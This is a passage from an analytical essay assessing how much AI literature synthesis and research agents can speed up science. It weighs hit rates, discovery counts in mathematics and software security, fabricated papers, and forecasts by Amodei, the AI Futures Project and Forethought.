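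The announcement was wrong about novelty, but the searches succeeded. They found undiscovered public knowledge, some of it in old papers that used different terminology, and a mathematician could close each problem by reading the proof and confirming it. A similar search in cell biology would return papers whose claims somebody would still have to replicate.

A later project shows how much checking such work requires. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues ran a Google system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They graded 200 candidate solutions and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a trivial reading of the question, and 13 solved the problem Erdős had meant. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and the solutions to the other five appeared to be new. A hit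 rate of 6.5% is tolerable when experts can reject a bad proof in hours, but it would be far too low if each candidate needed a year of work with mice.

Zitnik (2026) draws the same contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Where checking takes almost no time or money, systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, and the cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back is "still often anecdotal".

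Machine learning lies somewhere in between. In November 2026, Ahmad and colleagues published *A Society of AI Scientists*, the largest study of AI agents doing research of this kind. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies, with a shared server for papers and chat rooms for discussion. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used small language models so that other agents could rerun them.

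The agents were good at checking when they ran the code. Some turned 276 referee criticisms into small programs and ran them on the original data. Major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. One agent withdrew its own paper after discovering that the test answers had leaked into its program. Without the leak, the program's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

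Referees that read only the text did much worse. They noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections openly mentioned the limitation. Literature synthesis systems risk the same errors, since most published papers give them only text. The agents also misread their own results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed.

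New ideas were scarcer. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies of continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 papers on the subject from leading conferences. They found a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution in 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies, and a fix that beat the best existing method in 76% and 11%, respectively. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because conferences select papers for novelty and success, while the agents' studies were not selected this way. In a fairer comparison with 202 human preprints, the agents scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. But two AI models gave those scores from the text alone, and the same project found that text-only judges could not reliably tell real papers from scrambled ones.

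### What hit rate these cases support

Pooling Co-Scientist's drug studies gives a crude success rate of 55% (six of 11 tests), with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%. Three of five existing drugs and one of three newer candidates were active against leukaemia cells, and tests in liver organoids supported two of three kinds of target. The total excludes the gene-transfer case, which the team chose because it already knew the answer.

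The true rate is probably lower, for reasons that Swanson's cases also illustrated, although with only 11 tests luck could have made the reported rate too low. Specialists picked the five leukaemia drugs from a longer list, so the figure partly reflects their judgement. Failures are also less likely to be published. If ten laboratories each test three hypotheses from a system that is right only 20% of the time, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one laboratory will see two or more successes. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will see a hit rate of 67% or higher. Google gave many research groups early access to Co-Scientist, and nobody has published a count of everything they tried.

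Projects that report their failures have lower success rates. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning idea from hypothesis to finished paper, one of which succeeded. In the study of 936 agents, negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the agents' studies supported their main hypothesis. Neither figure applies to drug research, but the second comes from a nearly complete record.

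A system's hit rate also depends heavily on how new its ideas have to be. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose general laws about AI research. They asked for accurate laws in some runs and novel ones in others, and the model either read up to 100 papers per topic or relied on memory. They then searched papers from the following six months for evidence.

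| What the researchers asked for | Share of evidence in favour, memory only | Share of evidence in favour, with papers | Laws with any later evidence, with papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate laws | 88% | 90% | 51% |
| Novel laws | 34% | 61% | 16% |

Reading the literature made little difference to safe predictions but almost doubled the support for novel ones. This is some of the best evidence that literature synthesis improves hypotheses rather than just producing more of them. The novel laws still did much worse than the safe ones, and later papers tested few of them. This was a backtest with AI models as judges, so it has the weaknesses described earlier. Jansen and colleagues used it because testing thousands of theories by experiment was not feasible.

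A drug that works in a laboratory dish still has to pass several more tests. An industry analysis of 2011 to 2020 found that about 8% of drug programmes that entered human trials ended in approval. Repurposed drugs should do better on safety, but they must still be effective. BenevolentAI has had a failure as well as its success with baricitinib. In 2023 the company announced that BEN-2293, an eczema treatment aimed at targets its software had identified, was safe in a trial but reduced itching and inflammation no better than a placebo.

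## Whole-field statistics: has the rate of discovery changed?

To tell whether a field's rate of discovery has risen, researchers need more than a few successful hypotheses. They have to count the field's discoveries over many years and see whether the count began to climb faster once AI systems became useful. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026 in *Notes*, a series of rough research updates from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

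### Where the counts have risen

METR gathered the public series of discoveries it could find and checked whether their slopes changed around January 2026. Because this method doesn't depend on who or what made each discovery, it can pick up uncredited AI help, but it also picks up the effects of other causes, such as bigger budgets. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

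The sharpest rise is in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The last column of the table counts the 2026 reports that credit an AI system or come from someone at an AI security company.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Marked as AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | About 8 times | 15 |
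| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | About 11 times | 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | About 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | About 2.5 times | 26 |

Severe flaws have generally increased less than minor ones. The number of catalogued flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw, so it is too early to tell whether most of the extra discoveries matter.

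For mathematics, METR's evidence of a rise was weaker. Monthly preprints in combinatorics went from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but a preprint may contain nothing important. Old lists of open problems are a better measure, because mathematicians chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. By August, AI had helped to settle one problem on Stephen Smale's list of 18, and one and a half on Ben Green's list of 100. Ma, Tang and Xu had settled another of Green's. Even counting the half as a whole, that makes three of Green's problems in eight months. Mathematicians had been solving just under two a year, and at that rate they would solve three or more in eight months by chance about one time in eight. Solutions to Erdős's problems also increased in 2026, but they had already increased in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain, and the dates of the solutions are unreliable.

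Results from October and November made the rise in mathematics much harder to doubt. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made headway on roughly 9%. The same day, OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

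Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The maintainers of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The problem appears on three of METR's five lists: Smale's, David Hilbert's from 1900, and the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had previously solved only one. But the mathematical record is sound, so this progress is weak evidence about combining findings that may be false.

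METR found no clear acceleration in algorithm optimisation, the work of making a program do a fixed task faster or better. The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made it 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems have made five credited contributions, a fairly small share of the progress. METR found this puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a simple system set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

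### Cheap checks and other explanations

Results are easier to check in the two areas with a rise than in most of science. A security engineer can run an attack and see whether it works, and a computer can check a formal proof. Zitnik drew a similar contrast between such fields and biomedicine, where tests are slow and expensive.

Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because a faster algorithm is also easy to check by timing it. METR suggests several other explanations. Companies may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. For example, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing them. Language models may also be better suited to some problems than to others, and some fields keep better records. AI companies may be hiding their best algorithms from competitors. OpenAI has said that work by one of its models made its systems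 generate text over 15% more efficiently, a gain that would not appear in any public contest.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) suggest another possibility in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low apples. Each new model quickly makes the improvements within its reach, and then gains become scarce until a stronger model arrives. If so, a heavily studied program like Stockfish would have few easy improvements left, while the world's software would have many flaws that nobody had looked for.

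METR has no series for biology, medicine or materials science. It says that scientists in such fields mostly judge one another's work qualitatively, and that where a single number does exist, checking is usually easy. Its series therefore come from the areas where AI has the best chance of speeding up progress. Even a count of new medicines would not yet help much, because a drug approved in 2026 usually began as an idea about ten years earlier. So the note gives no evidence either way about the fields where researchers have mostly used literature-based discovery.

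### More papers, but perhaps no more progress

Measures of progress across science as a whole are slower and rougher. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, collected several in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) and argue that the number of papers published no longer tracks progress. Annual publications grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Yet when Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining growth in computing power, crop yields and life expectancy has taken more and more researchers.

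Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every such measure has flaws. For instance, one index of how "disruptive" papers are rates the paper on AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning program that predicts protein structures, as not disruptive. They are more confident that progress has slowed relative to money and researchers than that it has slowed in absolute terms. If the number of scientists doubled while the number of findings per year stayed the same, each scientist would be half as productive on average.

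Their main explanation is a shortage of attention. Scientists can read only so many papers, and as the number grows they concentrate on the famous ones. An author who needs publications then has less reason to risk an unusual idea. AI would make this worse by making papers easier to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They also fear that AI will let scientists keep wrong theories for longer by making good predictions from them, as astronomers did when they kept adding small circles to an Earth-centred model of the planets.

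A commenter on the essay objected that AI leaders who promise a century of progress in a decade mean future systems, not those of 2025. The mathematics of autumn 2026 partly supports this objection. Another reply is that literature synthesis could relieve the shortage of attention, since software can read the obscure papers that scientists skip. This holds if the system ranks papers by merit, but not if it favours papers that are already famous, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect existing search tools do.

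A similar dispute followed in July 2026, when H. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, wrote that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive, because people have to check the errors it introduces. Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026) that universities are to blame for rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, and that AI has only made cheating easier. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly agree about the incentives. But if cheating is easier, the record will contain more bad papers whoever is to blame.

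Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), measured how much scientists published and how wide a range of topics they covered, using 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found 310,957. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers.

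To measure range, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to the paper farthest from it. This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, probably because AI users go where data are plentiful. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, and some covered nearly the same ground with no sign that their authors knew of each other. A good search tool could prevent some of that duplication.

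Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science's focus, but they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole may not have narrowed. Most of the AI papers used older methods, such as image classification, so the result may not apply to language models used to synthesize the literature. Scientists who choose to use AI may also differ from their colleagues in ways the researchers could not measure.

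### Formulaic and fabricated papers

Public health databases make it easy to produce extra papers. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) recruits about 10,000 Americans every two years, and its latest round recorded over 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. If no two variables were related, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 12,000 "significant" links.

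In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for NHANES papers that link a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They treated 28 papers on depression as one study with 28 tests and applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Only 13 links remained significant. Some of the other 15 may still be real, but the correction may also have been too lenient because it did not include unpublished tests.

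Many papers also used only part of the data without explaining why. One paper on diabetes and an index of inflammation used data from 2003 to 2018, and another used data from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. Researchers can easily make an analysis selective by choosing the years after seeing the results.

Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools have contributed to the surge, but they did not determine which papers AI helped write. The count had already jumped in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Free software that downloads NHANES data straight into analysis programs may also have contributed.

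*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, a follow-up by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), looked for papers that repeated an NHANES analysis of the same factor and condition. The researchers found 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. They also had language models rewrite published papers on three topics, and altered the numbers. Each new manuscript took about two hours, and a leading plagiarism checker found no source that matched more than 5% of the text, which is the usual warning level.

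Such repetition can mislead a synthesis system that counts papers. Three of the papers reported a link between low vitamin D and depression. A more thorough analysis of NHANES found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, and the more thorough one had two. To avoid this problem, a system would have to count separate data sets. Counting independent research groups, which helped with the drug and gene claims, would not work here because all the groups used the same survey.

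Other papers contain no real data. Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell places on the author list. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) estimate that suspected paper-mill output doubles every 18 months, while the total number of papers doubles every 15 years (as reported in Times Higher Education, *‘Sophisticated global networks’ undermining science, finds study*).

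Estimates of how many papers are fake vary with the method. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts the share at 5.8% of biomedical papers in 2023, or about 107,800. If it kept growing at the rates Richardson and colleagues found, about a fifth of new biomedical papers would be fake in 2026.

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a program on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles. It flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. The program wrongly flagged 4% of presumed genuine papers in one test and 1% in another. Correcting for its errors gives a true share of about 7% or 10%, depending on the test. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers then fell slightly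 in 2023 and 2024, perhaps because journals had become stricter or because paper mills had switched to AI-written text that the program missed.

### From fake papers to later reviews

A fabricated paper does more damage when other people build on it. If a review repeats its claim, an AI system that reads both may count them as separate sources. If someone then uses the system to write another paper, the claim gains a third source, although nobody has done an experiment. Reynolds and colleagues, in *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* (2025), warn that AI-generated papers could make evidence reviews unreliable in this way. The University of Cambridge, where they work, says they propose a network of constantly updated databases that would remove compromised studies and recalculate the results.

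The measured effect of paper-mill articles on systematic reviews is still small. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences against a list of 10,409 retracted paper-mill articles. They found that 299 reviews, or 0.15%, had used at least one as evidence. About a third of the citations came after the retraction, when a simple check would have shown that the article had been retracted.

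The true share of affected reviews is probably higher, because most paper-mill articles have never been retracted. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill articles over 20 years, about 40 times as many as Tang and Cai could look for. If reviewers used the unretracted articles just as often, about 6% of reviews would be affected. That percentage is a rough guess, because careful reviewers may reject many suspicious papers that no journal has retracted.

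A bad study doesn't always change a review's conclusion. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) examined meta-analyses that included clinical trials retracted for any reason. Removing those trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and changed its size by more than half in 15.7%. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that the trials were included in 847 systematic reviews, and that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

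These studies counted retracted papers rather than AI-written ones, so they show how bad papers get into reviews but not how much AI has added to the problem. The effect on combined findings depends on the subject. Suppose 49% of genuine findings hold up and fabricated ones never do. If a tenth of papers are fabricated, the chance that both links in an ABC inference hold falls from 24% to 19%, so ordinary unreliable research remains the larger problem. But Scancar and colleagues' program flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer, and if all of those were fabricated, the chance would be about 15%. It could be much lower for a little-studied molecule if the only papers on it came from a paper mill, and a search for neglected connections is likely to turn up such molecules.

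## Forecasts of AI-driven research speed-up and what they assume about the record

Counts of past discoveries can't show how fast science will go once AI systems improve. Several prominent forecasters expect AI to make research about ten times faster, some within a few years. Errors in the published record weaken these forecasts only if the speed-up is supposed to come from reading published papers, so it helps to estimate how much reading alone could contribute.

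### What faster reading can contribute

If the share of confirmed findings that hold up stays the same, the speed-up formula has only two factors left:

findings per year = tests per year × hit rate

Literature synthesis can raise the number of tests by saving time, and the hit rate by helping a team choose better tests.

The gain from saved time has a ceiling. Suppose a project takes one year, and reading and planning take a share f of it. If a tool makes reading and planning s times as fast, the project takes (1 − f) + f/s years. The team can then complete more projects by a factor of:

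speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

This is Amdahl's law, formulated in 1967 for computers that split a calculation among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that does not get faster.

If f is 25%, a tool that reads and plans ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.29. If reading and planning become instant, as the table assumes, the speed-up is 1/0.75, or 1.33. A better hit rate multiplies this figure.

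| Share of the project spent on reading and planning | Same hit rate | Hit rate up by a fifth | Hit rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

All these inputs are assumptions. Measuring f would require records of how research teams spend their time. A count of reading hours would not be enough, because a biologist who reads while cells grow would not finish the project sooner if an AI did the reading faster. An AI system that also analyses data and writes up results speeds up a larger share of the work. If that share is 60%, the ceiling on the overall speed-up is 2.5.

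Over most of the plausible range, the hit rate matters more than the time saved. Doubling it speeds up research as much as making half of the project instant. A lower hit rate can also cancel the gain from saved time. With f at 25%, if instant reading leads to slightly worse ideas and the hit rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, the speed-up is exactly 1. For the same f, a tenfold speed-up from synthesis alone would require the hit rate to rise from 10% to 75%.

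A team could also spend the saved time on more reading. If it checks 1,000 papers instead of 50 before choosing an experiment, it won't finish sooner but may choose a better experiment. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a similar reply to Amdahl, that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems (Gustafson's law).

### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. He guesses that once such AI exists, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

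Amodei discusses the "garbage in, garbage out" objection, that AI can analyse data better but can't improve the data. He replies that he has in mind a virtual biologist rather than a data analysis tool. It would design experiments, direct the people or robots who run them, and invent new ways of measuring things. Most of the gain would therefore come from new experiments, and errors in old papers would matter mainly when they led the AI to design bad experiments.

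Amodei's forecast still relies partly on existing knowledge. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks scientists who were better at making connections could make hundreds more. His example is CRISPR, which is a natural defence system in bacteria. By his account, biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

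The history of CRISPR only partly supports the idea that automated reading can speed up discovery. Researchers reported the repeated DNA in 1987 without knowing what it did. In 2005, several groups searched public databases and found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. A program might have noticed this earlier, once the databases held enough viral DNA. But it took laboratory work to show in 2007 that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 that its cutting enzyme could be aimed at a chosen sequence. Automated reading could have saved only some of those 25 years. CRISPR is also a case where the suggested connection turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the equally suggestive findings that led nowhere.

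Amodei expects AI to speed up research by a factor of ten rather than a hundred because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that even his timetable is too fast, given such limits and the need for instruments, institutions and real-world data. By contrast, a participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get around these bottlenecks.

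Clinical trials are the hardest part of the forecast to believe. OpenAI puts their average length at nearly 7.5 years. If a drug takes ten years from idea to approval, making everything before the trials instant would give a speed-up of 10/7.5, or 1.33 again. Amodei thinks the whole process could take about a year. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. He also points out that the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines won approval in nine months.

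He is right that strong effects are easier to detect. A trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. But the vaccine trials could finish quickly because thousands of people were catching the virus every day. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease would need years of follow-up even if it worked perfectly, unless researchers found an early sign of the disease that reliably predicted the outcome.

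Long trials delay each drug but don't necessarily limit the number of drugs approved per year. If companies ran ten times as many trials at once, they might eventually get ten times as many approvals. The first of the extra drugs would still arrive about 7.5 years later, after most of the period covered by a 5-to-10-year forecast.

Amodei has since repeated the prediction with an earlier starting point. In the essay, the 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). In November he made a similar prediction about cancer and Alzheimer's in a video for investors (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). These versions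 make sense only if powerful AI is already here or very close. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, so he had a financial interest in an optimistic forecast.

### The AI Futures Project and research on AI itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the sharpest speed-up in AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They conclude that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7 (about 2^0.8). METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would mean AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.2 to 2.4.

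Lifland and colleagues now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

This gain comes from new experiments and depends little on published papers. AI agents write code, run it and help decide what to try next. One of the group's methods extrapolates "research taste", roughly a researcher's skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Research taste corresponds to the hit rate in the two-factor model. This method gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Another method extrapolates how much more productive employees say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028.

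Self-reported speed-ups are a weak basis for forecasts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared a METR study, in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, with an internal Anthropic survey whose average was about fourfold. METR believes its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The true speed-up may be well above 1.2 times, but the gap between the two results is a good reason not to extrapolate from surveys alone.

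Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If programming takes half of a project and becomes four times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.6 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Experiments need computing power as well as staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a shortage of computing power could hold back progress if better models and more experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

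### Forethought's century in a decade

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a broader forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It covers technology as a whole, and predicts a century of progress in less than ten years once AI can do as much of the thinking in research as people do. The argument uses an equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

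Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. Forethought sets λ at 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so a 100-fold increase in effort counts as only about a 32-fold increase. It sets β at 2.4 because ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

With these values, technology grows by 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4%. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold. It would then have to grow by 40% a year for a decade, or another 29-fold, to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, bringing the total increase to about 620-fold. In Forethought's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which would produce more than 300 years of progress.

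The equation treats thinking as the only input. The Forethought paper acknowledges this and discusses an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each extra researcher adds less because progress has to wait for experiments. The growth rate then depends on the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises it only about 13-fold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. By the same formula, a 620-fold increase would raise it less than sixfold. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments, and there is little direct evidence on that.

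Forethought expects the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and fields that can rely on simulation, so most of the speed-up it forecasts comes from reasoning that can be checked. It expects smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, though AI could design much better experiments and re-use old data there. Flaws in the published record would affect this re-use of data more than any other part of the forecast. The SCORE project found data for only 24% of the papers it checked, and reanalysis can't correct fabricated data.

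The forecast is also for average progress across fields, so a century of progress in a decade could happen with none in medicine if mathematics and computing advanced fast enough. An average is a legitimate way to measure technological progress, but it doesn't support Amodei's predictions about disease.

AI researchers are divided on whether automating research would greatly speed up technological progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked about the argument that, if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41% to 60% chance of being broadly correct, as in earlier rounds of the survey since 2016.

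### Economic models with a slowest task

Many economists argue that fast fields cannot make up for slow ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several of their models. Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that even if AI replaced people in producing ideas, the sectors that are hardest to improve would limit growth. Jones (2026) calls these sectors "weak links". Davidson and colleagues (2026) disagree, and show that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

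*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. It describes AI research, but the reasoning also applies to other fields. Suppose AI can do a share a of research tasks, and has unlimited computing power to do them. People do the rest. The most that research output can rise is:

maximum speed-up = (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another, and here it lies between 0 and 1. If σ is 0, nothing can replace the missing work, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with automated tasks taking no time. Automating 25% of tasks then gives a speed-up of 1.33, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90%. If σ is 0.5, automating 25% gives a speed-up of 1.78, and automating 68% is enough for a tenfold speed-up.

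This helps explain why the forecasts differ so much. Optimists may think that a brilliant design can replace five ordinary experiments, while pessimists think that each experiment has to be run anyway. Who is right depends partly on how reliable the published record is. A chemist who can trust published measurements can look one up and skip the experiment. If half of those measurements are wrong, more reading is a poor substitute for the experiment, and σ is lower.

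None of these models has a separate term for false findings. Research output counts as real progress in them, whether it is a proof, a program or an unreplicated paper.

### Does a flawed record cap the speed-up?

These forecasts compare future progress with past progress, and past scientists also worked from a flawed record. If half of confirmed findings hold up both with and without AI, both rates of progress are halved and the speed-up, which is their ratio, stays the same. A flawed record lowers the speed-up only if AI depends on papers more than scientists do, or makes the papers worse.

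AI would depend more on published findings if most of its gain came from combining them. Suppose scientists' own ideas succeed 10% of the time, hypotheses from a sound chain of two findings 50%, and hypotheses from an unsound chain 5%. If both links hold in 24% of chains, as SCORE's replication rate would imply, the AI's hypotheses succeed about 16% of the time. With instant reading and f at 25%, the speed-up is 2.1. With a perfectly sound record, the success rate would be 50% and the speed-up 6.7. The true loss from an unreliable record would be smaller than this difference, because scientists would also have better ideas of their own if the record were sound.

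Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay from an economics blog, relies on existing papers more than the other forecasts do. It argues that AI can already read a whole scientific literature in minutes and should produce many new findings just by working across specialities. One reader, a theoretical physicist, describes asking a language model whether a concept exists in other fields and getting a list of its different names. This is useful, and the matches are easy to check. But most of the essay's best examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where a reader can check a published argument line by line, so they are weak evidence about cell biology.

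The objection is strongest in biomedicine. The experiments in the Brazilian project replicated less often than SCORE's claims did, and testing a hypothesis in patients takes years, so a false lead can take up much of a ten-year forecast period. Amodei's virtual biologist could detect such errors through its own experiments, but only as fast as those experiments can be run.

Social science has a similar replication problem, though some of its tests are much faster. Noahpinion cites researchers who can now create tailored survey experiments in about 15 minutes. They still have to recruit participants, and detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes nearly 800 people, which costs about $2,400 at an assumed $3 each. A wrong paper on political messages can therefore be corrected much more quickly and easily than one on the long-term effects of schooling.

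In mathematics the objection has little force, because a computer can check a formal proof without relying on anyone's reputation.

AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine in how easily results can be checked. Published machine-learning papers often fail to reproduce, but a company can test a method on its own computers before using it. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* points out that AI researchers can do their whole job on a computer, while biologists need laboratories and human subjects. A company can also keep records of its failed experiments, which protects it from publication bias in its own results. These safeguards are incomplete because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a company can't afford to repeat its largest training runs just to check them.

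### Could AI repair the record?

Optimists can reply that AI will also fix the literature. Noahpinion gives examples of scholars, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who have used AI to find errors in their own papers. Automated audits cost little compared with new experiments, but they miss false results that arose by chance and negative results that nobody wrote up. AI can also make the literature worse, since a dishonest scientist can have it try analyses until one gives a significant result.

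Fully repairing the record requires new data, and nobody knows what that would cost with automation. The estimate of fake papers in 2023 implies that biomedical researchers published about 1.86 million papers that year. Repeating one experiment from each at $1,300, the most that the Brazilian project allowed, would cost about $2.4 billion. The real cost would be far higher, because that limit excluded expensive experiments. In machine learning, SAI's agents reran papers at a median cost of about $8,900, which a large AI company could easily afford for any method it planned to use.

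It makes more sense to repeat only the findings that someone is about to rely on. Suppose a hypothesis depends on two published links, each of which holds 49% of the time, and the final test costs $1 million. A laboratory that goes straight to the final test will run about 4.2 tests, at a cost of $4.2 million, for each hypothesis that rests on two sound links. It could instead repeat the first link for $50,000, repeat the second only if the first holds, and run the final test only if both do. The cost per sound hypothesis then falls to about $1.3 million:

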